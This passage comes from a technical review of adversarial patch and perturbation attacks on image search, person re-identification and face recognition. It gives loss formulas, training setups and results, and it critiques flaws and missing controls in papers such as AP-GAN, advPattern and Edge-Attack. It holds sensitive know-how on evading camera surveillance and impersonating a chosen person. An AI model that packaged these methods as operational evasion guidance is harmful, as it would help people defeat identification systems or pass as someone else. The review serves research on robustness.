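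The loss also doesn't involve the gallery. Images similar to the query have embeddings near the query's, so moving the query's embedding far enough usually takes it away from all of them. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) likewise notes that its attack on image search doesn't require access to the searched collection.

### The other three losses and the training

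Three more losses control how the patch looks. The GAN loss uses squares instead of the usual logarithms, which makes training more stable. The generator minimises the average of (D(x′) − 1)², where D is the discriminator's estimate that the patched image is real. If D gives 0.2, the loss is 0.64, and if D gives 0.9, it is 0.01. The content loss is the sum of the squared pixel differences between x′ and x, so it pulls the patch towards the part of the picture it covers. Total variation keeps the result smooth. The generator minimises

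L = L_GAN + 1 × L_content + 8 × L_attack + 10 × L_tv.

For the landmark tests, Zhao and colleagues trained the generator on 1,691 unlabelled photographs of landmarks. They made ten passes through the set in batches of 32, for a total of only about 530 updates.

Once trained, the generator no longer needs the retrieval network, which makes AP-GAN a semi-white-box attack. Zhao and colleagues say the architecture could stay unknown even during training, because AP-GAN uses only the network's embeddings. But the generator is trained by gradient descent, so the attacker must calculate how each pixel affects those embeddings. In practice, this requires the network itself or a substitute for it.

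They also varied the loss weights in attacks on a ResNet50 person re-ID network, using Market-1501, a collection of pedestrian images from several cameras. Retrieval mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.722 without a patch and 0.117 with a patch made using the standard weights. Halving the attack loss weight raised mAP to 0.359, while doubling it lowered mAP only to 0.101. Removing the content loss or total variation made the attack slightly stronger, with mAP at 0.110 and 0.102 respectively.

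Zhao and colleagues did not test AP-GAN without its GAN loss, but they had run that test on UAA-GAN. Without a discriminator, UAA-GAN lowered mAP on a landmark test to 0.091, compared with 0.093 for the full version, but its perturbations were more conspicuous. The GAN therefore improved the appearance of UAA-GAN's perturbations without strengthening the attack. Zhao and colleagues call AP-GAN's patches visually natural, but they judged this by eye, without a survey or a measurement.

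### Results on landmark search

The tests on landmark images used Oxford5K and Paris6K, which contain 5,062 and 6,412 photographs, with 55 queries each. A 200 × 200 pixel patch in the centre of the query covered 5.09% of a 1,024 × 768 image. The targets were VGG16 and ResNet101, each with maximum pooling (MAC) and with GeM.

The table gives mAP. The universal perturbation figures are those printed in *AP-GAN*, and the UAA-GAN figures are for training on the same 1,691 photographs.

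| Collection and network | No attack | Universal perturbation, whole image | UAA-GAN, whole image | AP-GAN, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford5K, VGG-MAC | 0.818 | 0.341 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| Oxford5K, VGG-GeM | 0.849 | 0.409 | 0.093 | 0.289 |
| Oxford5K, ResNet-MAC | 0.769 | 0.317 | 0.182 | 0.413 |
| Oxford5K, ResNet-GeM | 0.862 | 0.329 | 0.137 | 0.276 |
| Paris6K, VGG-MAC | 0.788 | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.126 |
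| Paris6K, VGG-GeM | 0.860 | 0.361 | 0.177 | 0.267 |
| Paris6K, ResNet-MAC | 0.852 | 0.337 | 0.329 | 0.374 |
| Paris6K, ResNet-GeM | 0.907 | 0.265 | 0.262 | 0.295 |

The patch severely degraded retrieval with every network, but Zhao and colleagues overstate its effect when they say all four systems were completely disrupted. With ResNet-MAC on Oxford5K, 41 of the 55 attacked queries still returned a correct image in the first ten results.

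VGG16 was more vulnerable with maximum pooling than with GeM, as one would expect if a few strong responses can dominate the embedding. ResNet101 was more vulnerable with GeM, so the pooling method alone does not predict how well a network resists a patch.

For VGG-MAC on Paris6K, the paper reports a rank-1 accuracy of 0.009 under attack, which is impossible with 55 queries because a single success would give 0.018. The intended value may be 0.09, or 5 successful queries.

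The comparison with the universal perturbation also contains a contradiction. Zhao and colleagues write that AP-GAN did more damage on every network except ResNet-MAC, but in their own results the universal perturbation also did more damage to ResNet-GeM on Paris6K (0.265 against 0.295). *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* reports 0.321 for that case, and with that paper's figures, the claim would hold. The two papers' figures also differ on the other networks, by up to four points, and *AP-GAN* does not explain where its numbers come from.

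Even with consistent numbers, this comparison would favour AP-GAN, because a universal perturbation has to work on every image without adjustment, whereas AP-GAN computes a new pattern for each query. *AP-GAN* does not mention UAA-GAN, which is a fairer comparison because it also adapts to the query and uses the same attack loss and target networks. UAA-GAN did more damage than AP-GAN in seven of the eight cases, although it could change each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range. Confining the attack to a patch therefore made it weaker, and the reason to accept this would be that a patch can work in front of a camera.

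### Results on people and vehicles

For person re-ID, the patch was a circle 60 pixels across. Zhao and colleagues tested the networks ResNet50, which computes one embedding for the whole picture, and MGN, which combines features of the whole picture with features of separate horizontal parts. They also ran three well-known whole-image attacks designed for classifiers (FGSM, BIM and DeepFool). The table gives mAP on Market-1501 and a similar collection, DukeMTMC-reID.

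| Collection and network | No attack | Gaussian noise, whole image | Three attacks on classifiers | UAA-GAN | AP-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, ResNet50 | 0.722 | 0.537 | 0.597 to 0.598 | 0.010 | 0.117 |
| DukeMTMC-reID, ResNet50 | 0.650 | 0.421 | 0.231 to 0.335 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Market-1501, MGN | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.708 to 0.734 | 0.116 | 0.298 |
| DukeMTMC-reID, MGN | 0.874 | 0.700 | 0.618 to 0.706 | 0.045 | 0.313 |

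AP-GAN beat the attacks on classifiers in every row, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such attacks do not suit retrieval. But they don't say how strong they allowed those attacks to be. The noise column comes from the UAA-GAN study, which used random noise of the same strength as UAA-GAN's perturbation as a control. On Market-1501 with ResNet50, this noise did more damage than any of the three optimised attacks, which suggests that those attacks ran at a very low strength or were badly matched to the task. On DukeMTMC-reID, where the three attacks did better, AP-GAN led the best of them by less than four points.

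MGN resisted the patch better than ResNet50. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the patch leaves most of the picture intact, so the features of the other parts remain usable. This may contribute, but something else about MGN must also help, because it also held up better against UAA-GAN, which alters every part of the picture.

The test on vehicles produced no usable result. Zhao and colleagues put a triangular patch on pictures from the vehicle dataset VeRi776 and attacked a different network. They report an mAP of 0.117 and accuracies of 0.156, 0.278 and 0.351 at ranks 1, 5 and 10. All four numbers are identical to those for ResNet50 on Market-1501. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree to three decimal places on all four, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The accompanying text discusses these values as if they were correct.

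### How much of the damage comes from the pattern

Zhao and colleagues did not test a grey or random control patch. The closest substitute is a version of AP-GAN that they trained without the attack loss. Its patches had the same size and position but were not trained to fool the network. On Market-1501, these patches lowered mAP from 0.722 to 0.628, while the full AP-GAN lowered it to 0.117. On DukeMTMC-reID, they lowered it from 0.650 to 0.621, while the full AP-GAN lowered it to 0.195. The adversarial pattern thus appears to cause most of the drop.

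This is only a partial control. Without the attack loss, the content loss trains the generator to reproduce the part of the image the patch covers. A perfect copy would hide nothing, so the test probably underestimates the effect of covering part of a person. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* gives a better idea of that effect for a comparable attack. Random patches lowered mAP by 15 points on one network and 4 on another, both trained on Market-1501. If covering part of a person has a similar effect in AP-GAN's case, the pattern still accounts for most of the drop in performance.

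This is less certain at larger sizes. The table gives mAP for ResNet50 with circular patches of different diameters. Zhao and colleagues do not state the size of the re-ID images, so the second column assumes 256 × 128 pixels, a common input size.

| Diameter in pixels | Share of a 256 × 128 image | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC-reID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.607 | 0.554 |
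| 40 | 3.8% | 0.313 | 0.439 |
| 60 | 8.6% | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| 80 | 15.3% | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 24.0% | 0.017 | 0.022 |

A 100-pixel circle would span most of the width of such an image and hide much of the person's clothing, which re-ID relies on heavily. The version without the attack loss was tested only at the standard size, so it is unknown how much of the final drop a harmless circle would have caused.

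### Patches on networks they were not made for

On Paris6K, Zhao and colleagues also trained AP-GAN on one network and tested its patches on the others. The table gives the mAP of each attacked network.

| Attacked network | No patch | Patches made on VGG-MAC | Patches made on VGG-GeM | Patches made on ResNet-MAC | Patches made on ResNet-GeM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-MAC | 0.788 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.562 | 0.473 |
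| VGG-GeM | 0.860 | 0.295 | 0.267 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| ResNet-MAC | 0.852 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.374 | 0.382 |
| ResNet-GeM | 0.907 | 0.424 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0.295 |

Changing the pooling method had little effect on the attack, but changing the backbone usually weakened it. Patches made on VGG16 worked almost as well on ResNet101 as patches made on ResNet101 itself. Against ResNet-GeM, for example, the VGG-GeM patch (0.377) performed about the same as the ResNet-MAC patch (0.378). Patches made on ResNet101, however, were much weaker against VGG-MAC.

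When transferred between the two backbones, AP-GAN's patches cut mAP by 29% to 58%, while the universal perturbation cut retrieval scores by 18% to 24%, although the latter range averages several measures and collections. A patch can change its pixels far more than a faint perturbation can, which may help it transfer. Without a control patch, it is also unclear how much of the patches' effect comes from hiding the middle of the building.

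Zhao and colleagues conclude that AP-GAN could attack a completely unknown network. Their test was easier than that because all four networks came from the release by Radenović and colleagues, who had tuned them for landmark search in the same way. The tests also did not cover foundation models, which came later.

### The claim of a physical attack

Zhao and colleagues list as a contribution that an attacker can print the patches and carry them past a camera, but they did not print any. To imitate changes of viewpoint, they digitally moved, resized, flipped or rotated the finished patches before pasting them in. The table shows the resulting mAP for ResNet50, with the patch trained without the attack loss for comparison.

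| Patch | Market-1501 | DukeMTMC-reID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| Made without the attack loss | 0.628 | 0.621 |
| AP-GAN, unchanged | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| AP-GAN, flipped | 0.299 | 0.202 |
| AP-GAN, rotated | 0.287 | 0.259 |
| AP-GAN, resized | 0.279 | 0.615 |
| AP-GAN, shifted | 0.505 | 0.339 |

Shifting the patch restored almost two thirds of the lost mAP on Market-1501. Resizing it restored over 90% on DukeMTMC-reID and left the patch barely stronger than one made without the attack loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both changes greatly weakened the attack, yet conclude that it is robust to such transformations. They don't say how far they shifted or resized the patches. The rank-5 accuracy listed for the resized patch on DukeMTMC-reID is 0.925, which is higher than the 0.907 without any patch and identical to the rank-10 value, so this row may also contain an error.

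The weakness is unsurprising, because the generator trained only on patches in the centre of the picture. Expectation over transformation might have helped. A more basic obstacle to a physical attack is that AP-GAN computes each patch from the finished photograph. A pedestrian would need to predict the photograph, print the matching patch and then appear in exactly the same pose and light. Even then, the patch would not match the next frame.

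The experiments also added the patch only to the query image. Someone wearing it as a sticker would carry it past every camera, so it would appear in the gallery images too. Having the same conspicuous sticker in two pictures might even increase the similarity the network computes between them, which would make the person easier to track.

The AP-GAN paper is unclear about whether its patches hide the image beneath them, as a sticker would. Its formula replaces the covered pixels, but the text repeatedly describes adding the perturbation to the image, with a limit of half the brightness range per pixel. If the attack adds the pattern, the image underneath shows through, an effect that ordinary printing on opaque paper cannot reproduce.

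AP-GAN therefore demonstrates a digital attack by someone who can edit the query file before the search. But UAA-GAN's attacks were usually stronger and harder to see in this setting.

### Whole-image attacks under other conditions

An attacker using UAA-GAN also needs to know little about the subject of the search. Zhao and colleagues trained one version on 2,000 general photographs from ImageNet instead of the landmark pictures. This version lowered mAP for VGG-MAC on Oxford5K to 0.044, compared with 0.080 for the version trained on landmarks, though it was usually somewhat weaker on ResNet101. In a face search, UAA-GAN reduced rank-1 accuracy from 71.3% to 21.5%.

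A commercial search engine reveals neither its network nor its embeddings. Li, Li and colleagues, in *QAIR*, worked with nothing but the ranked list of images that such a system returns. They call an attack successful if none of the first K results for the original query appears among the first K for the altered one. This criterion alone gives the attacker no direction, since most small changes leave some of the results in place. They therefore designed a loss that falls gradually as the original results move down or disappear. Each position i has a weight

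wᵢ = (2^(K−i) − 1) / (sum of the same expression over all K positions),

and each original result that is still on the list contributes its old weight multiplied by its new one.

With K = 3, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the list stays the same, the loss is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the top two images swap places, it falls to 0.375. If the top image drops out and the second stays where it is, it falls to 0.0625. The attack repeatedly tests a small change to the image and moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

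Li and colleagues first built a substitute network to choose promising changes. They submitted a random image, used some of the results as new queries, and repeated this until they had enough rankings to imitate, which took 1,111 queries. In their tests with K = 16, the attack succeeded for 90% of product photographs, with an average of 35 queries per image, and for 69% of bird photographs, with an average of 93. They suspect that it is less effective when the gallery holds many relevant images. Against Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, it succeeded for 98% of 1,000 photographs, with an average of 33 queries. These averages spread the queries used to build the substitute over many images. An attacker with a single photograph would still need to make all 1,111.

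Success here means only that the results changed. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, by Li and colleagues, reports a similar test on Google's image search, in which 63% of the images returned for 100 original queries were missing from the results for the altered ones. Where the correct answers were known, their attack made the results worse, but mostly at the top of the list. For the product photographs, the share of queries with a correct image in first place fell from 72% to 2%, while 83% still had one among the first 1,000.

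Other attacks try to make the system return particular images. Tolias and colleagues optimised each altered query separately. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *GAN-Based Adversarial Attacks on Image Retrieval* describes ATA-GAN, which trains a generator once and can then imitate any target image. The generator combines features from the original and target images into a perturbation. The university reports that the altered queries returned lists more than 91.2% similar to the target's, but it does not say how it calculated the similarity or how visible the perturbations were.

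### Later patches against retrieval

*Three-in-One* (2024) reviews attacks on retrieval, most of which alter the whole image. A few later studies used patches instead, and several of them avoid AP-GAN's main practical weakness by making one patch for many images.

In *AdvHash*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked systems that store each image as a short string of bits, called a hash code, and compare images by counting the bits that differ. Their single patch makes any query from a chosen class return images from another chosen class. They select one code to represent the target class and optimise the patch until the codes of all the patched images are close to it. Unlike AP-GAN, AdvHash requires class labels.

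Two related methods target general-purpose image encoders, which many systems use to compute embeddings. AdvEncoder (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, 2023) trains a generator to produce one patch from a fixed random input. Like AP-GAN, it pushes the embedding of each patched image away from that of the original. A push in an arbitrary direction may leave the embedding among those of similar images, so AdvEncoder adds a loss that changes the image's fine texture, on which neural networks rely heavily.

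In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) attack searches that match images to text. They point out that a patched photograph of a dog may be grouped with cats when compared with other images and still match the word "dog". Their generator therefore pushes the image away from its caption as well as from its original embedding. It also disrupts the neighbourhood of each image by maximising the change in the probabilities that two images are neighbours.

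*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) includes a much simpler kind of attack on a region of the image. Some of its patches contain pixels copied from an earlier camera image or from the map's reference images. These are not strictly adversarial patches, because they are not optimised, but making them requires no knowledge of the network.

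The closest successor to AP-GAN is the generator in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*. It also computes a patch from the query in a single pass, but its loss is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the patched and original images, with no farthest image or margin. During training, the patches appear at random positions and under random distortions, unlike AP-GAN's. The researchers trained the generator against one re-ID network, OSNet, and tested it on a ResNet50 not used in training. The table gives mAP in per cent.

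| Patch | OSNet, used in training | ResNet50, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 72 |
| Random | 75 | 68 |
| Adversarial | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial, natural-looking | 5 | 43 |

The unrestricted patch was as destructive on the unseen network as on the one it was made for, which is unusual when an attack is moved to a different backbone. Both networks were trained on the same dataset, Market-1501, which may have helped the patch transfer. The natural-looking patch, made with a diffusion model, lost most of its strength on the unseen network, where it lowered mAP by only 25 points more than a random patch.

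The same generator can also make one person resemble another. An attempt succeeds if the similarity to the target person exceeds a set threshold, which happened in 54% of cases with a ResNet50 and 27% with FaceNet, a face recognition network. The researchers discuss printing and wearing the patches, but their results, like AP-GAN's, are all digital.

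## Printed patterns against person re-identification

Unlike AP-GAN's digital patches, a printed pattern appears in both the query and the wearer's gallery pictures, which could make the wearer easier to find.

Suppose the wearer's pictures from two cameras have embeddings of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the most similar stranger scores 0.5. The pattern adds a vector of length one to each of the wearer's embeddings, at right angles to all the original embeddings. The table gives the similarity to the query after rescaling the embeddings to length one.

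| Effect of the pattern | Wearer's picture from the other camera | Most similar stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adds the same vector in both cameras | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Adds a vector in each camera, at right angles to each other | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the pattern increases the margin by which the wearer outranks the stranger, while in the third row the stranger ranks first. To evade a search, a worn pattern must therefore affect the embedding differently in each camera.

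### How advPattern separates the cameras

In *advPattern*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) designed printed patterns to attack person re-identification. The patterns exploit the fact that pictures from one camera share a common look but differ widely from those taken by other cameras.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the re-ID network fully but cannot alter the query or the gallery, and does not know which recordings someone will later search. The attacker can secretly place cameras where the surveillance cameras are and take photographs from each position. Wang and colleagues rule out the simpler option of changing clothes between cameras because it might attract attention.

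The basic method uses one photograph of the attacker from each camera. If s is the similarity score that the network gives two pictures, and x′ᵢ is the photograph from camera i with the pattern δ on the clothes, the attacker solves

min over δ of Σ s(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ), summed over all pairs of different cameras.

The method distorts the pattern to match each camera's perspective before pasting it in. With three cameras, the sum covers the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3.

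A pattern made this way may work only at the spots where the attacker stood for the photographs. Wang and colleagues therefore took pictures at many distances and angles, and added shifted and resized copies. At each step, they draw a triplet at random: two pictures a and b from the same camera and a third, c, from a different one. The objective becomes

min over δ of E[s(a′, c′) − β s(a′, b′)],

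where β sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes pictures from different cameras apart. The second keeps pictures from the same camera together, so that the pattern has a consistent effect wherever the wearer stands in front of that camera.

If β is 1, a pattern with a similarity of 0.50 between cameras and 0.90 within one camera scores −0.40, while a pattern with 0.45 and 0.50 scores −0.05. The method selects the first, although the second has a slightly lower similarity between cameras. Because the second term preserves matches within one camera, a search of that camera's other recordings could still find the wearer. The tests did not cover this case, because the wearer's gallery pictures all came from other cameras.

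To prepare the pattern for printing, the method randomly changes brightness and blur during optimisation and penalises total variation. Wang and colleagues also tried the non-printability score but found it hard to balance with the other terms, so they excluded very bright and saturated colours instead. A mask gives the pattern the outline of a logo or graffiti.

### Impersonating another person

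Evasion succeeds if the search returns anyone but the wearer. In impersonation, it must return one particular person. For this, the pairwise objective also rewards similarity to a picture t of the target:

min over δ of Σ [s(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − α (s(x′ᵢ, t) + s(x′ⱼ, t))].

The version for many positions adds a picture of the target to each triplet:

max over δ of E[s(a′, t) + λ₁ s(a′, b′) − λ₂ s(a′, c′)].

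The weights α, λ₁ and λ₂ balance the aims, which partly conflict. Pictures that all resemble the target also resemble one another. If two pictures each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target, the similarity between them is at least 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. An impersonator therefore cannot make pictures from different cameras as dissimilar as someone who only wants to evade can.

### What came from printed clothes

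Wang and colleagues used Market-1501 and their own dataset, PRCS, which contains 10,800 images of 30 people from three cameras on campus streets. They attacked two networks, model A and model B. Both were trained to identify people, and model A was also trained to decide whether two images show the same person.

In the digital tests, each of the 30 people took a turn as the attacker. The gallery held 12 patterned pictures of the attacker from other cameras, pictures of the other 29 people, and pictures of 750 people from Market-1501. On photographs not used to make the patterns, rank-1 accuracy for finding the attacker was 4.2% with model A and 10.4% with model B. Without patterns, the two models reached 87.9% and 84.7% on PRCS.

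For the printed test, five of the 30 people attached patterns to their clothes and stood at 14 positions, 4.4 to 9.7 metres from one of the cameras and at angles of 13° to 47°. Wang and colleagues tested evasion only on model A and impersonation only on model B.

*advPattern* summarises evasion as a fall in rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%, but only the second figure comes from printed clothes. The first is model A's ordinary accuracy on PRCS. In the detailed results, the network always found the five wearers when they wore no pattern, so accuracy fell from 100%. The 14 printed results also average 25.7%, not 27.1%. The attack was therefore somewhat stronger than the summary suggests. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) repeats both figures without this distinction.

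In the impersonation tests with printed patterns, the search ranked the target first in 47.1% of cases, and mAP for the target was 67.9%. Printing weakened this attack too, since rank-1 accuracy in the digital tests on model B was 78.4% for targets from PRCS and 68.7% for targets from Market-1501.

Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries per position, but all the printed rank-1 results are multiples of 20%, so each seems to be a count out of five people. The table converts the percentages back into these counts.

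| Number of wearers, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: positions where the search still found this many | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Impersonation: positions where this many passed as the target | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Evasion was least effective at two positions, about 8 and 9 metres away and at angles of around 40°. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance and angle. But the search found only one of the five wearers at the position with the widest angle, and two at the most distant position. With so few people, these differences may be due to chance.

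The printed pattern changed the similarity scores much less than the digital one. The average score between a wearer's pictures fell by 0.14, to 0.69, compared with 0.48 in the digital tests. The smaller fall was often enough for a stranger to rank first, though it might not have been in a gallery with fewer people.

The test had no control print, such as an ordinary logo, to show whether a visible print helps or hinders the search. The same pattern worn upside down, which Wu and colleagues tried against detectors, would be an even closer control. Without a control, part of the evasion result could come from covering the wearer's normal clothes. The impersonation result is better evidence that the printed pattern itself affected the network, because covering a shirt would rarely make someone resemble one randomly chosen person out of hundreds.

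### Matching infrared and visible pictures

Many surveillance cameras record in colour by day and in infrared at night. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (Su, Li and Gong, 2024) describes Edge-Attack, a two-stage attack on systems that match people between colour and infrared images. Colour doesn't help with this matching, so Su, Li and Gong assumed that the networks rely heavily on edges, such as the outlines of the body and clothes.

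The first trains a network to describe a person's edges. An existing edge detector produces five maps of each picture, at different levels of detail, and the new network combines them into one list of numbers. If V and I are these lists for a person's visible and infrared pictures, d is the distance between two lists, and p and q are different people, training minimises

d(Vₚ, Iₚ) − [d(Vₚ, V_q) + d(Iₚ, I_q)],

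summed over all pairs of people. This brings the two descriptions of one person together and moves different people apart. (The accompanying text describes the opposite, but only the formula makes sense.) Su and colleagues say that this stage needs no labelled data, yet it groups the pictures by identity, which is a label.

The second stage trains a patch generator taken from ViTGAN, a GAN built from transformers:

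1. extract the edge description from a visible picture of the person;
2. feed it to the generator, together with random numbers, to produce a patch;
3. add the patch to the visible picture, leaving the infrared picture unchanged;
4. compare the edge descriptions of the two pictures, and adjust the generator to increase the distance between them.

The edge network replaces the GAN's discriminator. The loss as published is the distance in the last step, so minimising it would make the pictures easier to match, whereas the stated aim requires the opposite sign. The attack is black-box because it never uses the re-ID network it is meant to fool.

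In digital tests on four networks and two datasets, the attack reduced rank-1 accuracy to below 5%, from original values of 47.5% to 91.1%. On one of the datasets, SYSU-MM01, the AGW network ranked the right person first for 1.1% of queries, in the top 10 for 11.2% and in the top 20 for 21.8%. Ranking the 95 test people at random would give about 1.1%, 10.5% and 21.1%, so AGW performed barely better than chance under attack.

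Su and colleagues also tested the generator without its five edge maps, which serves as a partial control. The patches it produced lowered AGW's rank-1 accuracy from 47.5% to 44.6% on SYSU-MM01 and, with visible queries, from 70.1% to 54.3% on RegDB. Most of the full attack's effect in digital tests therefore came from the edge information, not from the presence of a patch.

For the printed test, three people wore camouflage-style clothes made from the patches. The gallery contained 20 people, six photographed by the researchers and 14 from SYSU-MM01. The researchers attacked only AGW and ran 20 tests with changing galleries. The table gives the range across the three wearers, in per cent.

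| Search | Rank-1, ordinary clothes | Rank-1, printed clothes | Rank-5, ordinary clothes | Rank-5, printed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared query, visible gallery | 80 to 85 | 0 | 100 | 5 to 10 |
| Visible query, infrared gallery | 70 to 75 | 0 | 100 | 5 to 15 |

A random order would put the right person among the first five results in 25% of tests. The network's rate was lower than this for people wearing the printed clothes, so the clothes actively made the network score the two kinds of picture as different.

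It is less clear that the optimised pattern was responsible. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, explain that dyed patterns on fabric tend to disappear under the near-infrared light (around 850 nanometres) that night cameras commonly use, because dyes that look different in visible light reflect it almost equally. A printed shirt may therefore look patterned by day and plain at night. This matches Edge-Attack's training, which leaves the infrared picture unpatched, and largely avoids the problem of the pattern appearing in both query and gallery. But an ordinary camouflage jacket would have the same advantage. Su and colleagues did not test one and do not report how their clothes looked in infrared.

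The choice of network adds another uncertainty. AGW was trained on RegDB, whose infrared images are thermal, while those in SYSU-MM01 are near-infrared. A network trained for the cameras used in the test might have resisted the attack better.

### What three or five people can show

These tests show that someone wearing a printed pattern can defeat a particular re-ID network under the conditions tested, but they provide little evidence of how often this would happen with other people. A pattern that fails for most people could still work for all three volunteers in a test. If it worked for only 37% of people, it would work for everyone in a random group of three about one time in 20, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. With a group of five, a pattern that worked for 55% of people would have the same chance of a perfect result.

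More queries do not solve this, because the 20 Edge-Attack tests involved the same three wearers, and the advPattern test used the same five wearers at its 14 positions. A more convincing test would need more people, as well as cameras that were not used to make the patterns. One of advPattern's strongest assumptions is that the attacker has photographs from every camera in advance, and Wang and colleagues do not report what happens when the wearer walks past an unknown camera.

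Better controls are possible even with few volunteers. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) filmed five volunteers in adversarial, random-pattern and ordinary clothes, from all sides and at 2 to 15 metres. The target was a detector, but the same comparison would suit re-ID.

### Printed and displayed patches against face matching

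Face matching also compares embeddings, but the reference photograph is already on file and shows the person without a patch. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition therefore changes only one side of the comparison.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey, symmetrical patch for the forehead. Its method, GaP, starts with a blank patch and repeatedly tries 32 random soft-edged blobs, keeping the one that most reduces the similarity score from the face-recognition network ArcFace. GaP needs only these scores from the network. Ten people wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors.

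The digital figures in the table are the percentage of comparisons in which similarity fell below the system's threshold. The printed figures are the percentage of video frames in which the system misidentified the wearer.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet, not used to make the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised rectangle, digital | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Another person's forehead, digital | 5.7 | 68.2 |
| GaP, digital | 80.7 | 86.4 |
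| GaP, printed | 63.4 to 71.6 | 92.0 to 99.4 |

The patch clearly outperformed both digital controls on ArcFace. On FaceNet, a picture of someone else's forehead had much of the same effect, so the very high figures for the printed patch are weaker evidence than they seem. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not print the controls or report how often the systems misidentified the same people without a patch.

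Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed patches on a phone held near the mouth and tested them on a commercial face-recognition camera. They optimised the patches on three other face networks. Five volunteers made 125 attempts with each method. The new patch succeeded in 56% of attempts when optimised with a term for smooth colours and 48% without it, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. The researchers had expected smooth colours to be unnecessary on a screen. They report, without figures, that a black, white or random screen did not prevent recognition.

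Impersonation remains harder than evasion. *CAAP* (2026) reports this for printed patches in a palmprint recognition test with ten people and 400 photographs. The digital results in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* fit the same pattern. Impersonation is harder because the attacker has to move the embedding close to that of one particular face or palm, while almost any direction will do for evasion.

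### Current re-ID networks

No printed adversarial pattern seems to have been tried on a current re-ID network. The two networks in the advPattern test date from 2019 or earlier, and AGW, the only target of the printed infrared test, was published in 2021. Research in 2025 and 2026 has continued to use digital images. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* leaves physical tests to future work. In the supplement to *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked several networks, including the transformer TransReID, with faint noise over the whole picture. Citing privacy and legal concerns, they simulated a real-world test by adding noise to photographs of 50 pedestrians, which lowered one network's mAP from 74.7% to 32.4%.

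*PapMOT* (2025) shows that printed boards can also make a tracking system confuse identities at distances of 0.8 to 4.1 metres. The boards do this by creating false detection boxes, not by changing re-ID embeddings. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists measures of identity, distance and differences between cameras among the unresolved gaps in physical testing.

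The nearest physical evidence on newer designs comes from *DiffPhysBA* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a different kind of attack. The study added generated pictures of a purple bag to a re-ID network's training data so that the network would identify anyone carrying a real purple bag as a chosen person. With Market-1501 as the training set, the attack succeeded in 69% to 94% of physical tests on six networks, including the newer Swin and ConvNeXt. To measure the effect of the bag alone, the study also tested networks trained on clean data. When people carried the bag, the clean Swin network still returned the right person among the first ten results for 61% of queries, compared with 7% for the manipulated one. But the attack requires access to the training data, which someone who only wears a printed pattern does not have.

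## Whether a patch made for one task works on another

Systems that search for people across cameras usually run a detector first and pass only the people it finds to a re-ID network. A patch that fooled both would be more useful to an attacker than one that fooled either alone. No published study seems to have tried a patch made for retrieval on a detector, or the reverse. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns faint perturbations of whole images.

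### Four kinds of transfer

An attack transfers if it works beyond the conditions its maker optimised it for. For a patch, this can mean new images, another model for the same task, a model for another task, or a printed copy instead of a digital file. Evidence of one kind of transfer is not evidence of the others. Wu and colleagues optimised patches on COCO images that also worked on images from Pascal VOC and Inria, but the patches they made for Faster R-CNN had little effect on YOLO. Bayer and colleagues tested patches on 28 models, but all were detectors, so the tests did not cover transfer to another task.

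The usual definition of "transferability" doesn't capture these differences. Sharma and colleagues use the term for attacks on both unfamiliar models and unfamiliar datasets, so a paper may report good transferability after changing only the images, not the model.

Sharma and colleagues describe IPatch, which makes a segmentation network mislabel part of the scene far from the patch. Its creator used the same training framework to attack the detector YOLOv3. This shows that the method works for both tasks, but not that a patch made for one would work on the other.

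### What a 2022 survey credits to AP-GAN

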